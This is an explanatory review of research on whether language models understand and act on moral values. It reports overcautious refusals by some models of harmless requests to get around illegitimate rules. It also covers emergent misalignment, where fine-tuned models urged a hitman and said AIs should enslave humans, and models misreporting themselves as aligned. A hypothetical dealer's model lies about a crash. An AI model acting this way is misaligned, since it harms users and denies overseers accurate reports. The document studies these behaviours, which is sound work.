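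The questionnaire and the scenes in the 2024 study also concerned different situations, so a model might have had good reasons to weigh a value differently in a particular case. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same scenario for both tasks, so a change of circumstances can't explain a mismatch. The model first rates whether advice to the user should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values (+1), discourage it (−1) or do neither (0). It then writes the advice, either immediately or after four steps of explicit reasoning. The paper calls it pseudo-deliberation when the model reasons before it replies but the reply still doesn't reflect the values it endorsed.

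The evidence is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well models describe themselves, cites five papers in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings and four that found persistent gaps between the two. A gap could arise because the model doesn't notice that a value is at stake, because it notices but gives more weight to another consideration, or because it never held the value it stated. Comparing two sets of answers can't distinguish these explanations, but changing one detail of a case at a time can at least show which considerations the model responds to.

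## Behavioural tests of moral competence

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their main models, so outside researchers can't read or change the activations of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. The probing and steering experiments have mostly used much smaller open models. But anyone with an account can ask a closed model about a moral case, so behavioural tests are the only kind outsiders can run on many of the most capable systems.

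An answer also reflects everything the model does before it replies, including any step-by-step reasoning. Cho and colleagues found that models mostly stopped confusing moral with grammatical goodness when they reasoned first, so their quick ratings understated how well they could tell the two apart. Researchers can also give people the same cases and compare their answers with a model's, whereas they have no human value direction to compare with the model's.

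The drawback of behavioural tests is that an answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Researchers have to infer this from how the answers change across cases, so their conclusions depend heavily on which cases they choose.

### Why agreement with people on published dilemmas is weak evidence

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mostly check whether a model's judgements match people's on carefully prepared cases. Many of these cases come from published collections, which may be in the model's training data along with people's answers. In one, Heinz can't afford the only drug that would save his dying wife. Psychologists have discussed this case for decades, so a model can give a sensible verdict from memory.

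Suppose that a competent model would agree with people on 95% of cases. A model that only remembers what people have written might agree on 90% of published dilemmas, but on just 50% of unfamiliar ones with two possible answers. Each match on a published dilemma then favours competence over memory by a factor of 0.95/0.90, and each match on an unfamiliar one by 0.95/0.50. If the cases are independent, twenty matches favour competence by

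(0.95/0.90)²⁰ ≈ 3 for published dilemmas

(0.95/0.50)²⁰ ≈ 376,000 for unfamiliar ones

The percentages are invented, but any similar figures would give a large gap. Adding more published dilemmas makes up for it very slowly.

Published vignettes are also easy because, as Kilov and colleagues describe, their writers have already picked out what matters. They keep the obviously important facts, leave out the weather and the furniture, use words like "steal" and "save", and end by asking what somebody should do. Readers also assume that whatever a short story mentions is there for a purpose. By contrast, someone who comes across an injured stranger in the street has to notice for themselves that the injury matters and the stranger's coat doesn't.

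### The roadmap of Haas and colleagues

The *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, which introduced the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, also proposes how to test for competence. It starts from three obstacles, the most basic of which is that a model can produce a convincing moral answer by imitating its training data. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports that the paper calls this the facsimile problem, and that the output alone can't show whether a model is reasoning or repeating something.

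The remedy is to write cases that a model can't have read and that a model relying on resemblance would tend to get wrong. UAB Reporter, which interviewed co-author Joshua May, mentions one about artificial insemination in which a child's father is also the child's half-brother. This can happen when an infertile man's father donates sperm to the man's wife. The man raises the child as its father but is genetically its half-brother. Such a story shares words with stories about incest, but nobody in it has sex with a relative, and the child's genetic parents are unrelated. A model that condemns the arrangement as incest is probably just matching words. A good answer would identify any other objections, such as the effect on the child of learning the truth.

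Test writers also have to hide which answer they hope for. Oh and Demberg (2025) note in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that training models to match users' beliefs has led the models to prefer pleasing answers over true ones.

Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once, and each can change the importance of the others. Haas and colleagues call this moral multidimensionality. They propose changing the details of a case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. They also want researchers to repeat every case in different words and formats, because these can change a model's answer. In one study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

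The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism, meaning that what people accept varies between cultures and between areas of life, such as medicine and business. May and colleagues don't think a cleverer test can solve this. They suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures, but somebody would still have to decide which answers each culture's test should accept.

May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be. The proposals can support either conclusion because they predict a definite pattern of answers.

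### A lie to a spouse, in six versions

May illustrates the difference between relevant and irrelevant details with a lie to one's spouse, which can be excused if it hides a surprise party, but not because of the day of the week. Suppose Sam falsely tells his wife he is working late. The table shows how three imaginary models might judge the lie in different versions of the story.

| What Sam is really doing | Competent model | Model that condemns every lie | Model that has memorised the surprise-party exception |
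|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling with their savings, on a Monday | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same, on a Tuesday | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Planning her surprise party, on a Monday | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| The same, on a Tuesday | Fine | Wrong | Fine |
| Sitting for a portrait that he will give her | Fine | Wrong | Wrong |
| Planning a surprise party after promising her never to hold one | Wrong | Wrong | Fine |

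Changing the day doesn't distinguish the three models, since none of them reacts to it. The ordinary surprise party exposes the model that condemns every lie, but not the one that has memorised the exception, because surprise parties are the standard example of a harmless lie. That model gives the wrong answer only in the portrait story, where the same excuse applies without the familiar words, and in the broken promise story, which uses those words even though the excuse doesn't apply.

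Researchers would run each version many times, because a model's answers vary between runs. If a model accepts the surprise-party lie in 18 of 20 runs when the story is set on Monday and 17 of 20 when it is set on Tuesday, the difference is probably chance. If the figures are 18 and 8, the day is affecting the verdict. Rewording the story should likewise make no more difference than rerunning the same wording.

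But the day can matter. If Sam's wife has an operation on Tuesday and is counting on him to be there, "working late" on Tuesday is much worse than on Monday. A model that had learned to ignore days of the week would miss this, so a thorough test needs versions in which a normally trivial detail matters.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

In 2025, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people on twelve published vignettes, and then on twelve new cases based on stories from an unpublished collection. In the new cases, they removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Each model or person did five tasks, one for each part of moral competence as the researchers define it, from noticing the relevant features to seeing what information is missing. Almost 600 paid assessors in each experiment then compared pairs of answers.

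From these comparisons the researchers estimated a score *β* for each model, with lay people's answers at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the lay person's is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*)

The table converts the scores for identifying the relevant features into these chances. A dash means no statistically significant difference from 50%.

| Model | Published vignettes | New cases with irrelevant details |
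|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse than people at spotting what mattered, and two of those three also did worse at weighing it. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. These results fit the suspicion that published vignettes make it easier for models to spot what matters.

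The differences are small, however. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers won about two comparisons in five. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. The new cases were at once unfamiliar, free of moral vocabulary and full of irrelevant details, so nobody can tell which of these changes hurt the models. The two experiments used different lay answers as the reference, so part of the drop could come from better human answers in the second.

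Professional philosophers, who took part only in the experiment with new cases, did no better than lay people. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday stories. Or perhaps the assessors couldn't recognise a better moral analysis, in which case their verdicts on the models are doubtful too.

A much larger test by some of the same researchers uses no human assessors and has a more encouraging result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases. It then repeated the cases with distractions: an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details, or somebody else's chat with an AI. A model that isn't distracted should list the same relevant features both times.

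To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate network to turn each feature into a vector, matched every feature with the most similar one in the other list, and averaged the similarities. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.61 on average. Lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, scored much lower, sometimes no higher than unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

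It can't easily detect a small but decisive omission. Suppose that nine features out of ten have a close match with a similarity of 0.88, and that the tenth, the one on which the verdict depends, has vanished, so that its nearest match scores 0.50. The average is

(9 × 0.88 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.84

which is well inside the range that the researchers count as stable. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by listing the same vague features every time, such as "harm to others".

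The new cases differ from the old ones in a way that favours the models. The researchers removed morally loaded words from the 2025 cases. For the larger test, they scored cases with a dictionary of moral vocabulary and preferred the highest-scoring ones as the clearest examples of each moral foundation. So the newer models may be better at ignoring distractions, or the relevant facts may have been easier to spot. Running the newer models on the twelve cases from 2025 would help show which explanation is right.

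### When a value and a style always go together

Irrelevant details are harder to ignore when they always accompany the relevant ones. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend any doctor who takes time to explain the options, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

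One experiment tested whether nine models would follow the value behind a user's choices or a surface preference. It used eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties and five from Schwartz, and twenty surface preferences that people had rated as shallow. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices, in which one value always came with one surface preference, and then predicted a new choice in which the pairing was reversed. On average, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, whereas random guessing would follow it half the time. The best model followed it 40% of the time. Of the eleven values, the models followed tradition most often, at 51%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

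Showing a model more of the user's choices shouldn't change the result. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the value, and not the style, explains the choices are

odds after the choices = odds before × P(choices | value) / P(choices | style)

and the last fraction is 1, because both explanations predict every choice. However many choices the model sees, it should therefore end up exactly where it started. The models behaved in just this way: they followed the value 31% of the time after 5 choices and 30% after 20 or 40. The 30% thus measures what the models assume about people when the evidence is neutral, which is that style matters more to them than values. That is a questionable assumption for an assistant to make.

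In a follow-up, even telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%. Letting them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on surface features. The models could do the task when the prompt named the value behind each option, so their main difficulty was working out which value lay behind a series of choices.

It is unclear whether people would do better. In the human checks, participants who knew which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time, but they didn't have to infer the value from choices. The models were also early ones, the most recent being GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Predicting someone's preferences is also a different skill from judging a case well, although a moral adviser needs both.

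### Grading the reasoning

Both options in a dilemma are often defensible, so the verdict may be the least informative part of an answer. *MOREBENCH* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades the reasoning, using 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, for instance about whether to force down a friend's unappetising cooking. In others, an AI has to act; for example, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

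Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about these dilemmas, with at least twenty per dilemma. Every criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer scores 100 if it meets all the desirable criteria and none of the undesirable ones, and 0 if it meets all the undesirable criteria and none of the desirable ones. Another language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and its marks match those of human experts reasonably well but far from perfectly.

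MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that, on average, the models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% of those about logically connecting one consideration with another. One would expect this gap if the models had learned to sound inoffensive. A cautious answer can avoid giving harmful advice by saying very little, but it can't meet a criterion about weighing the friend's feelings against the meal without weighing them. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and science predicted how well it did.

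#### Are the criteria too strict?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar argue that the grading of this test is at fault. They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. The models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists, but the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72%. The models evidently knew of many considerations that they left out when they simply discussed the case.

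Zhu and Lazar also noticed that many criteria contain more than one requirement, such as that an answer be "suitable and humane". The instructions to the philosophers had ruled out such criteria, as well as ones that only a particular line of argument would meet. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44% of criteria that were too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

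This shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the criteria were phrased. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either a very small model reasons about ethics almost as well as one of the largest, or the new criteria no longer distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. To check the original criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately good, middling and poor analyses of thirty dilemmas. If the rewritten criteria still separated these, the higher scores would be much stronger evidence that the models reason well.

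Those analyses also provide the closest thing to a human comparison. Two groups of experts wrote good analyses of about 500 words, arguing for opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the original criteria, lower than the models' scores of 63 to 75 out of 100. The models may not be better reasoners, because the experts had a word limit and longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. But a score of 70 is clearly not evidence that a model reasons worse than a philosopher.

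#### Twelve models reconstruct arguments

Format explains a lot in another test as well. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics from a philosophical encyclopedia. They gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion and asked for the missing part. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's claims that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right claims that the model found:

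F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The scores were between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect, but a model can find the correct answer and still score low. If an argument has one correct conclusion and the model lists it along with three others, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/4, and its F1 is 0.4. Kierans and colleagues often saw this, because the prompt asked for every conclusion the premises support. Models also split conclusions such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims, and could get no credit for either.

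The researchers then varied the instructions for five models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most of the models. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but this overstates the improvement because the researchers picked each model's best result afterwards. With the same improved instructions for every model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

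So the format explains some of the low scores, but not all of the improvement, because telling a model that an argument has exactly three premises also gives it information about the answer. GPT-5.1 also kept a clear lead at working out conclusions, but the researchers don't trust the size of that lead. They chose the language model that graded the answers by how well its grades matched a human's on answers from two other models, one of them also from OpenAI, so it may grade answers written in a different style more harshly.

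The more important result from this study for moral competence is that scores on questions about conclusions hardly fell, and often rose, when the researchers removed the encyclopedia text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by at least 0.13. The models already knew these arguments or could guess them from the premises, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out recall.

### Changes of wording, in models and in people

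Good scores on ethics tests can depend on how the cases are worded. Kilov and colleagues recount that in 2022 Albrecht and others described language models that beat people on a standard ethics dataset. The researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant. MINT Lab cites a 2024 study in which the best models gave the same answer to differently phrased versions of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

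Part of such disagreement may have nothing to do with wording. If a model picks one of two options with probability *p* each time, whatever the wording, two of its answers agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If a model chooses one of two options with probability 0.8, two independently sampled answers to exactly the same question would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). To measure sensitivity to wording, researchers have to subtract this ordinary variation, or use settings under which the model always gives its most probable answer.

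Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, avoided the problem by reading the probabilities directly. They placed a short story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before a moral question. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points.

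Most of Llama's drop came from adding an extra story, whatever its mood, since an unpleasant story lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than a neutral one in any model. The story's mood mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 53 points higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and on these questions they had to answer immediately. The results therefore don't conflict with the stability that Kilov and colleagues found in much larger models, which could reason first.

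People are inconsistent too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Some critics question those experiments, but few would deny that mood and phrasing affect moral judgement to some degree. If people can be morally competent despite this, a model shouldn't fail a test of competence just because rewording a question sometimes changes its answer.

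This is a good objection to any test that demands perfect consistency. Lazar replies in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that other people and institutions hold human inconsistency in check, for instance by calling people to account, and that human limits needn't set the standard for AI. This supports asking more of models before anyone relies on them, but it doesn't show that an inconsistent model lacks an ability that an inconsistent person has. To show that, researchers would have to give people and models the same rewordings, compare whose answers change more, and check whether the rewordings that mislead models are ones that people hardly notice.

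### What newer models still get wrong

Lazar, who co-wrote several of these studies, thinks current models have basically mastered picking out the relevant features of a short written case. The evidence comes from models available by mid-2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Lazar's group still found two weaknesses in its tests of recent models, both involving details that should change an answer but don't reliably do so.

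Comparing many of a model's choices can reveal a gap between how it ranks outcomes and which ones it chooses. In one study, researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. A ladder might run from saving one old tree to saving a thousand. The models put the statements in the right order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had each model choose between every statement and a fixed alternative, twenty times each. The more trees the model could save, the more often it should have chosen the trees. The best models followed this pattern in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 10% for a base model.

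Some of the remaining failures may be noise. With twenty choices per statement, a rate near 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. Two neighbouring statements could easily swap places by chance, unless the scoring ignores small reversals. But models were more coherent on subjects that their later training probably covers than on others, and chance alone wouldn't obviously produce that difference. Lazar suspects that a chat model's steady character may not extend far beyond the subjects of that training.

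The other weakness concerns rules that don't deserve obedience. Lazar and two colleagues built test cases from situations on online forums in which people wanted help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without the authority to do so, and helping would harm nobody. In others a refusal was clearly justified. A rule's legitimacy is as relevant here as the surprise party is to Sam's lie, so a competent model should refuse much more often when refusal is justified.

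OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both cases. Grok, from xAI, instead helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they too refused some harmless requests. Lazar attributes these errors to the models' later training rather than a lack of ability. If that is right, a GPT model might be able to explain why a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone get around it.

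## Knowing what people value and acting on it

If a model can explain why a rule is absurd but still refuses to help anyone get around it, its knowledge doesn't determine what it does. That is only a nuisance here, but the same gap would be dangerous in a model that recognised a plan as harmful and carried it out anyway. A test of understanding can help detect this danger only if it measures something connected to the model's choices. But a probe that seems to detect a value could be picking up what a text is about, what people would approve of, or what the model itself is disposed to choose.

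### Topic, approval and choice

Suppose a used-car dealer uses a model to answer customers and tells it to sell as many cars as it can. A customer asks whether a car has ever been in a crash, and it has.

| Possible reply | Raises a question of honesty | People would approve | This model tends to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the crash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Politely denies the crash | Yes | No | Yes |
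| Denies the crash and insults the customer | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the showroom's opening hours | No | Indifferent | No |

A probe trained to distinguish texts about honesty from other texts would score the confession and both lies highly. A probe trained on people's ratings would score the confession highest. To pick out the polite lie, researchers would need a probe trained on the model's own choices.

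With most chat models, it is hard to tell what people approve of apart from what the model chooses. Developers train these models on people's preferences between answers, so the models usually choose what people approve of, and a probe for one will also predict the other. The two differ only when something leads the model to choose what people don't want, as the dealer's instruction does. A model could then judge correctly what people approve of and still choose something else, like the anthropologist who applies the hunters' rule correctly but eats her own steak.

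Because most value directions come from contrasting texts with and without a value, they are evidence about topic, or at best about approval.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Writers on AI risk discussed this gap long before language models could talk about ethics. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so he wishes for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that such a machine is safe only if it shares all its user's standards, because leaving out any one of them could allow it to grant a wish in a terrible way.

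One could object that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know that nobody wants their mother blown up. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who like Yudkowsky is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted this but denied that it solves the problem: the genie knows, but doesn't care. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A very capable AI will be able to work out what people value.
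2. It will act on the goals its developers gave it, and knowing people's values doesn't add them to those goals.
3. Developers have to set the goals before the AI becomes that capable.
4. At that stage, they have no system that can tell them exactly what to aim for.

The AI's knowledge therefore comes too late to help its developers, and the AI itself has no reason to correct a badly chosen goal.

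GPT-4 is some evidence against the claim that developers would have nothing to consult about human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguishes between understanding values, specifying them in a usable form, and caring about them. An AI that only understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when someone asks whether an outcome is good. Developers could in principle use such answers to specify which outcomes a more powerful system should pursue.

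Barnett argues, without claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, that MIRI's writers had treated specifying those values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and that it now looks easier than they expected. He also quotes Bensinger admitting that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early.

In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the complexity of values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions isn't enough. He made the same point in a note added to his 2007 story. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued that the hard part is singling out something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it, which takes more than answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does.

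Much of the exchange is about who said what years earlier. On AI itself, both sides accept that GPT-4 can judge many outcomes sensibly and that this alone doesn't make an AI care about them. They disagree about whether an AI that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person is good enough to define another system's goal. Barnett thinks this is a reasonable standard. One participant summarised his position as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks what is good. Another replied that code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short and wouldn't solve the problem.

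A judge can be good enough for giving advice but not for guiding a search through a huge number of plans. Suppose the judge gives top marks to a disastrous plan once in every 10,000 plans. Someone who asks about twenty plans has a 0.2% chance of encountering one. A system that searches a million plans for the highest rating will find about a hundred, and the ratings won't distinguish them from excellent plans. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument if future systems search that widely and treat the ratings as their goal. The argument is weaker for a system that mostly proposes the sort of plan a person would.

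Another participant pointed out that better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including harmful ones. Suppose it takes 100 bits of information to pick out human values from what a model knows, and 80 bits to pick out a harmful goal that fits the training equally well. If better knowledge reduces both figures by 40 bits, the harmful goal is still 20 bits simpler. If training favours simpler goals, the model's better understanding of human values hasn't made it any more likely to adopt them over the harmful goal.

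In the discussion, Yudkowsky's side was also asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shares Yudkowsky's view, answered that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the open question is whether powerful models would care robustly, meaning that they have no competing goals, their concern extends correctly to new situations, and it survives much stronger optimisation. Experiments on today's models can't settle that question, but they can test whether a model represents its own preferences at all.

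### Does a probe follow when preferences change?

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The model repeatedly received two tasks and had to choose one and complete it. The 10,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and each appeared in about fifteen comparisons. The study then gave every task a utility *μ*, a number that says how strongly the model prefers it, so that

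*P*(choosing A over B) = Φ(*μ*ᴀ − *μ*ʙ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance, and a task that leads by 1 has an 84% chance. Repeating the procedure produced nearly the same utilities, with a correlation of 0.94. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

The study then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations as it read that task alone. On new tasks, the correlation between prediction and utility was 0.86. The probe might only have been detecting topic, because knowing whether a task involves mathematics would help a good deal in predicting this model's choices. The study therefore left one of twelve topics out of the training and tested the probe on it. The correlation was still 0.82, compared with 0.35 for a probe on embeddings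 from a separate, small text model. It was 0.63 for the base version of Gemma, so instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the signal but not created all of it.

Changing the context is a stricter test. If the instructions say "You hate cheese", the topic of a task about cheese stays the same, so a topic probe should give it much the same score as before. But the model now chooses the task less often, so a probe that reads the model's preferences should give it a lower score.

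Gemma's probe passed this test. The study used sixteen prompts expressing love or hatred of eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. On tasks about the subject in the prompt, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. Other prompts set a subject against a type of task. For example, one said that the model loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, and the model was then offered a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In another test, two biographies differed in only one sentence, which expressed either an interest or a dislike. The probe ranked the task matching that interest first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons, and second in the other four.

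These results make it very unlikely that the probe detects only the topic. But the prompt describes somebody who hates cheese, and the probe may be detecting what that character would like. As a further control, researchers could tell the model that the user's brother hates cheese. If the model's choices stayed the same but the probe's score fell, the probe would be detecting anybody's preferences, not just those that guide the model's choices.

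The study also had the model play four characters. The probe, trained on the model's usual choices, predicted the choices of a practical Midwesterner and an art lover well, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.73. The correlation was 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist. Only the sadist role reversed the model's preferences, making harmful requests its favourite kind of task. The probe failed where the model's choices were furthest from what people would approve of. The probe's direction may partly represent what is acceptable for a decent assistant to do.

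The sadist's preferences were nonetheless present in the activations, because a probe trained on the sadist's own choices predicted them with a correlation of 0.68. Training on a mix of characters also helped, even with the total number of tasks fixed at 2,000. The average correlation across characters was 0.49 when the tasks came from one character and 0.71 when they came from four. Researchers who want to monitor a model's dispositions should therefore train their probe on more than its ordinary, well-behaved state.

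Steering showed that the direction has some influence on choices. The study added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. This changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17%, while random directions had almost no effect. But the model was already undecided on the 300 pairs, so the result doesn't show that the direction could overturn a firm preference.

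### Values with and without instructions

"You hate cheese" is also an instruction, and a model may follow it without having the preference. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* more directly separates having a preference from following an instruction. It uses 26,334 questions related to Schwartz's ten values, collected from real conversations. Models answered them both without special instructions and with a profile such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the relevant value.

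The study took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. Without instructions, this difference was the intrinsic vector, and with instructions, it was the prompted vector. "Intrinsic" means only that nobody asked for the value in that conversation. The study then removed each vector's component along the other to isolate what is specific to each.

The table shows how much each vector raised the expression of the intended value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

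| Vector added | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Free answers, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

The shared component seems to encode the meaning of the values. Vectors taken from English answers also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, and the shared directions were the ones that matched Schwartz's arrangement.

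The part found only in the intrinsic vector mostly makes the model's wording more varied. For the value of achievement, it makes the model use more everyday words such as "provide" and "consider", while the part found only in the prompted vector makes it repeat "achieve" and "excellence". The part found only in the prompted vector also makes the model more obedient. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors is similar for all ten values, and steering along it makes models follow unrelated instructions more closely, including harmful ones.

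Without the overlap, the prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect on the questionnaire but only half of its effect on free answers. One possible reason is that filling in a questionnaire already involves following instructions. When researchers tell a model to be fair, their tests may therefore measure obedience as well as fairness. A model that is fair only because it was told to be might stop being fair when the instructions change, so researchers should also test it with the instruction removed or reversed. The same caution applies to Gemma's apparent dislike of cheese.

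### Training that changes conduct

Further training can also make a model's behaviour diverge from what it knows about human values. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw, with no warning about the flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and said AIs should enslave humans.

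Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so what the model learned depended on the apparent intention behind the code. We would not expect this difference in a model that could not distinguish harming users from helping them.

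The effect doesn't appear in every model and is hard to measure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that stopping training early often avoided it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of a false alarm. A model trained on risky financial advice may give more of it when asked how to make a quick buck, but this is just the behaviour it was trained on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate doesn't show which behaviours changed, and that general damage to a model's abilities can look like misalignment.

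Emergent misalignment is a case of knowing without caring only if the trained model can still tell right from wrong. Several findings suggest it can. For example, Betley and colleagues' models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so they must have been able to recognise at least some kinds of harm.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. On prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are high partly because the researchers scored only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. The models also described themselves as much more harmful than before, although nobody had shown them examples of their behaviour.

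Vaugrante and colleagues then trained the models on the same questions with correct answers. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, and the two smaller models recovered less. Correct trivia answers don't teach ethics, so the largest model had probably kept most of what it had learned about harm while it was behaving badly.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* supports the same conclusion by showing that changing misaligned models' activations can make them behave well again without further training. The misaligned models had stronger features for a misaligned character and weaker features for a helpful assistant. If strengthening features already in the network can restore good answers, the training that misaligned the models can't have erased everything needed to produce them.

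Other results are harder to explain if the models' knowledge of values is intact. In Vaugrante and colleagues' study, the trivia-trained models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire moved towards the opposite pole, for example from care towards harm, while the shifts in models trained on insecure code were weak and inconsistent. But a model that understood care and rejected it could give the same answers as one that had lost the concept.

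Self-descriptions are also less reliable than that study alone suggests. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compared six kinds of narrow training and found that some of the models gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned. Such a model might be misjudging harm, or it might be judging harm correctly and misreporting the result.

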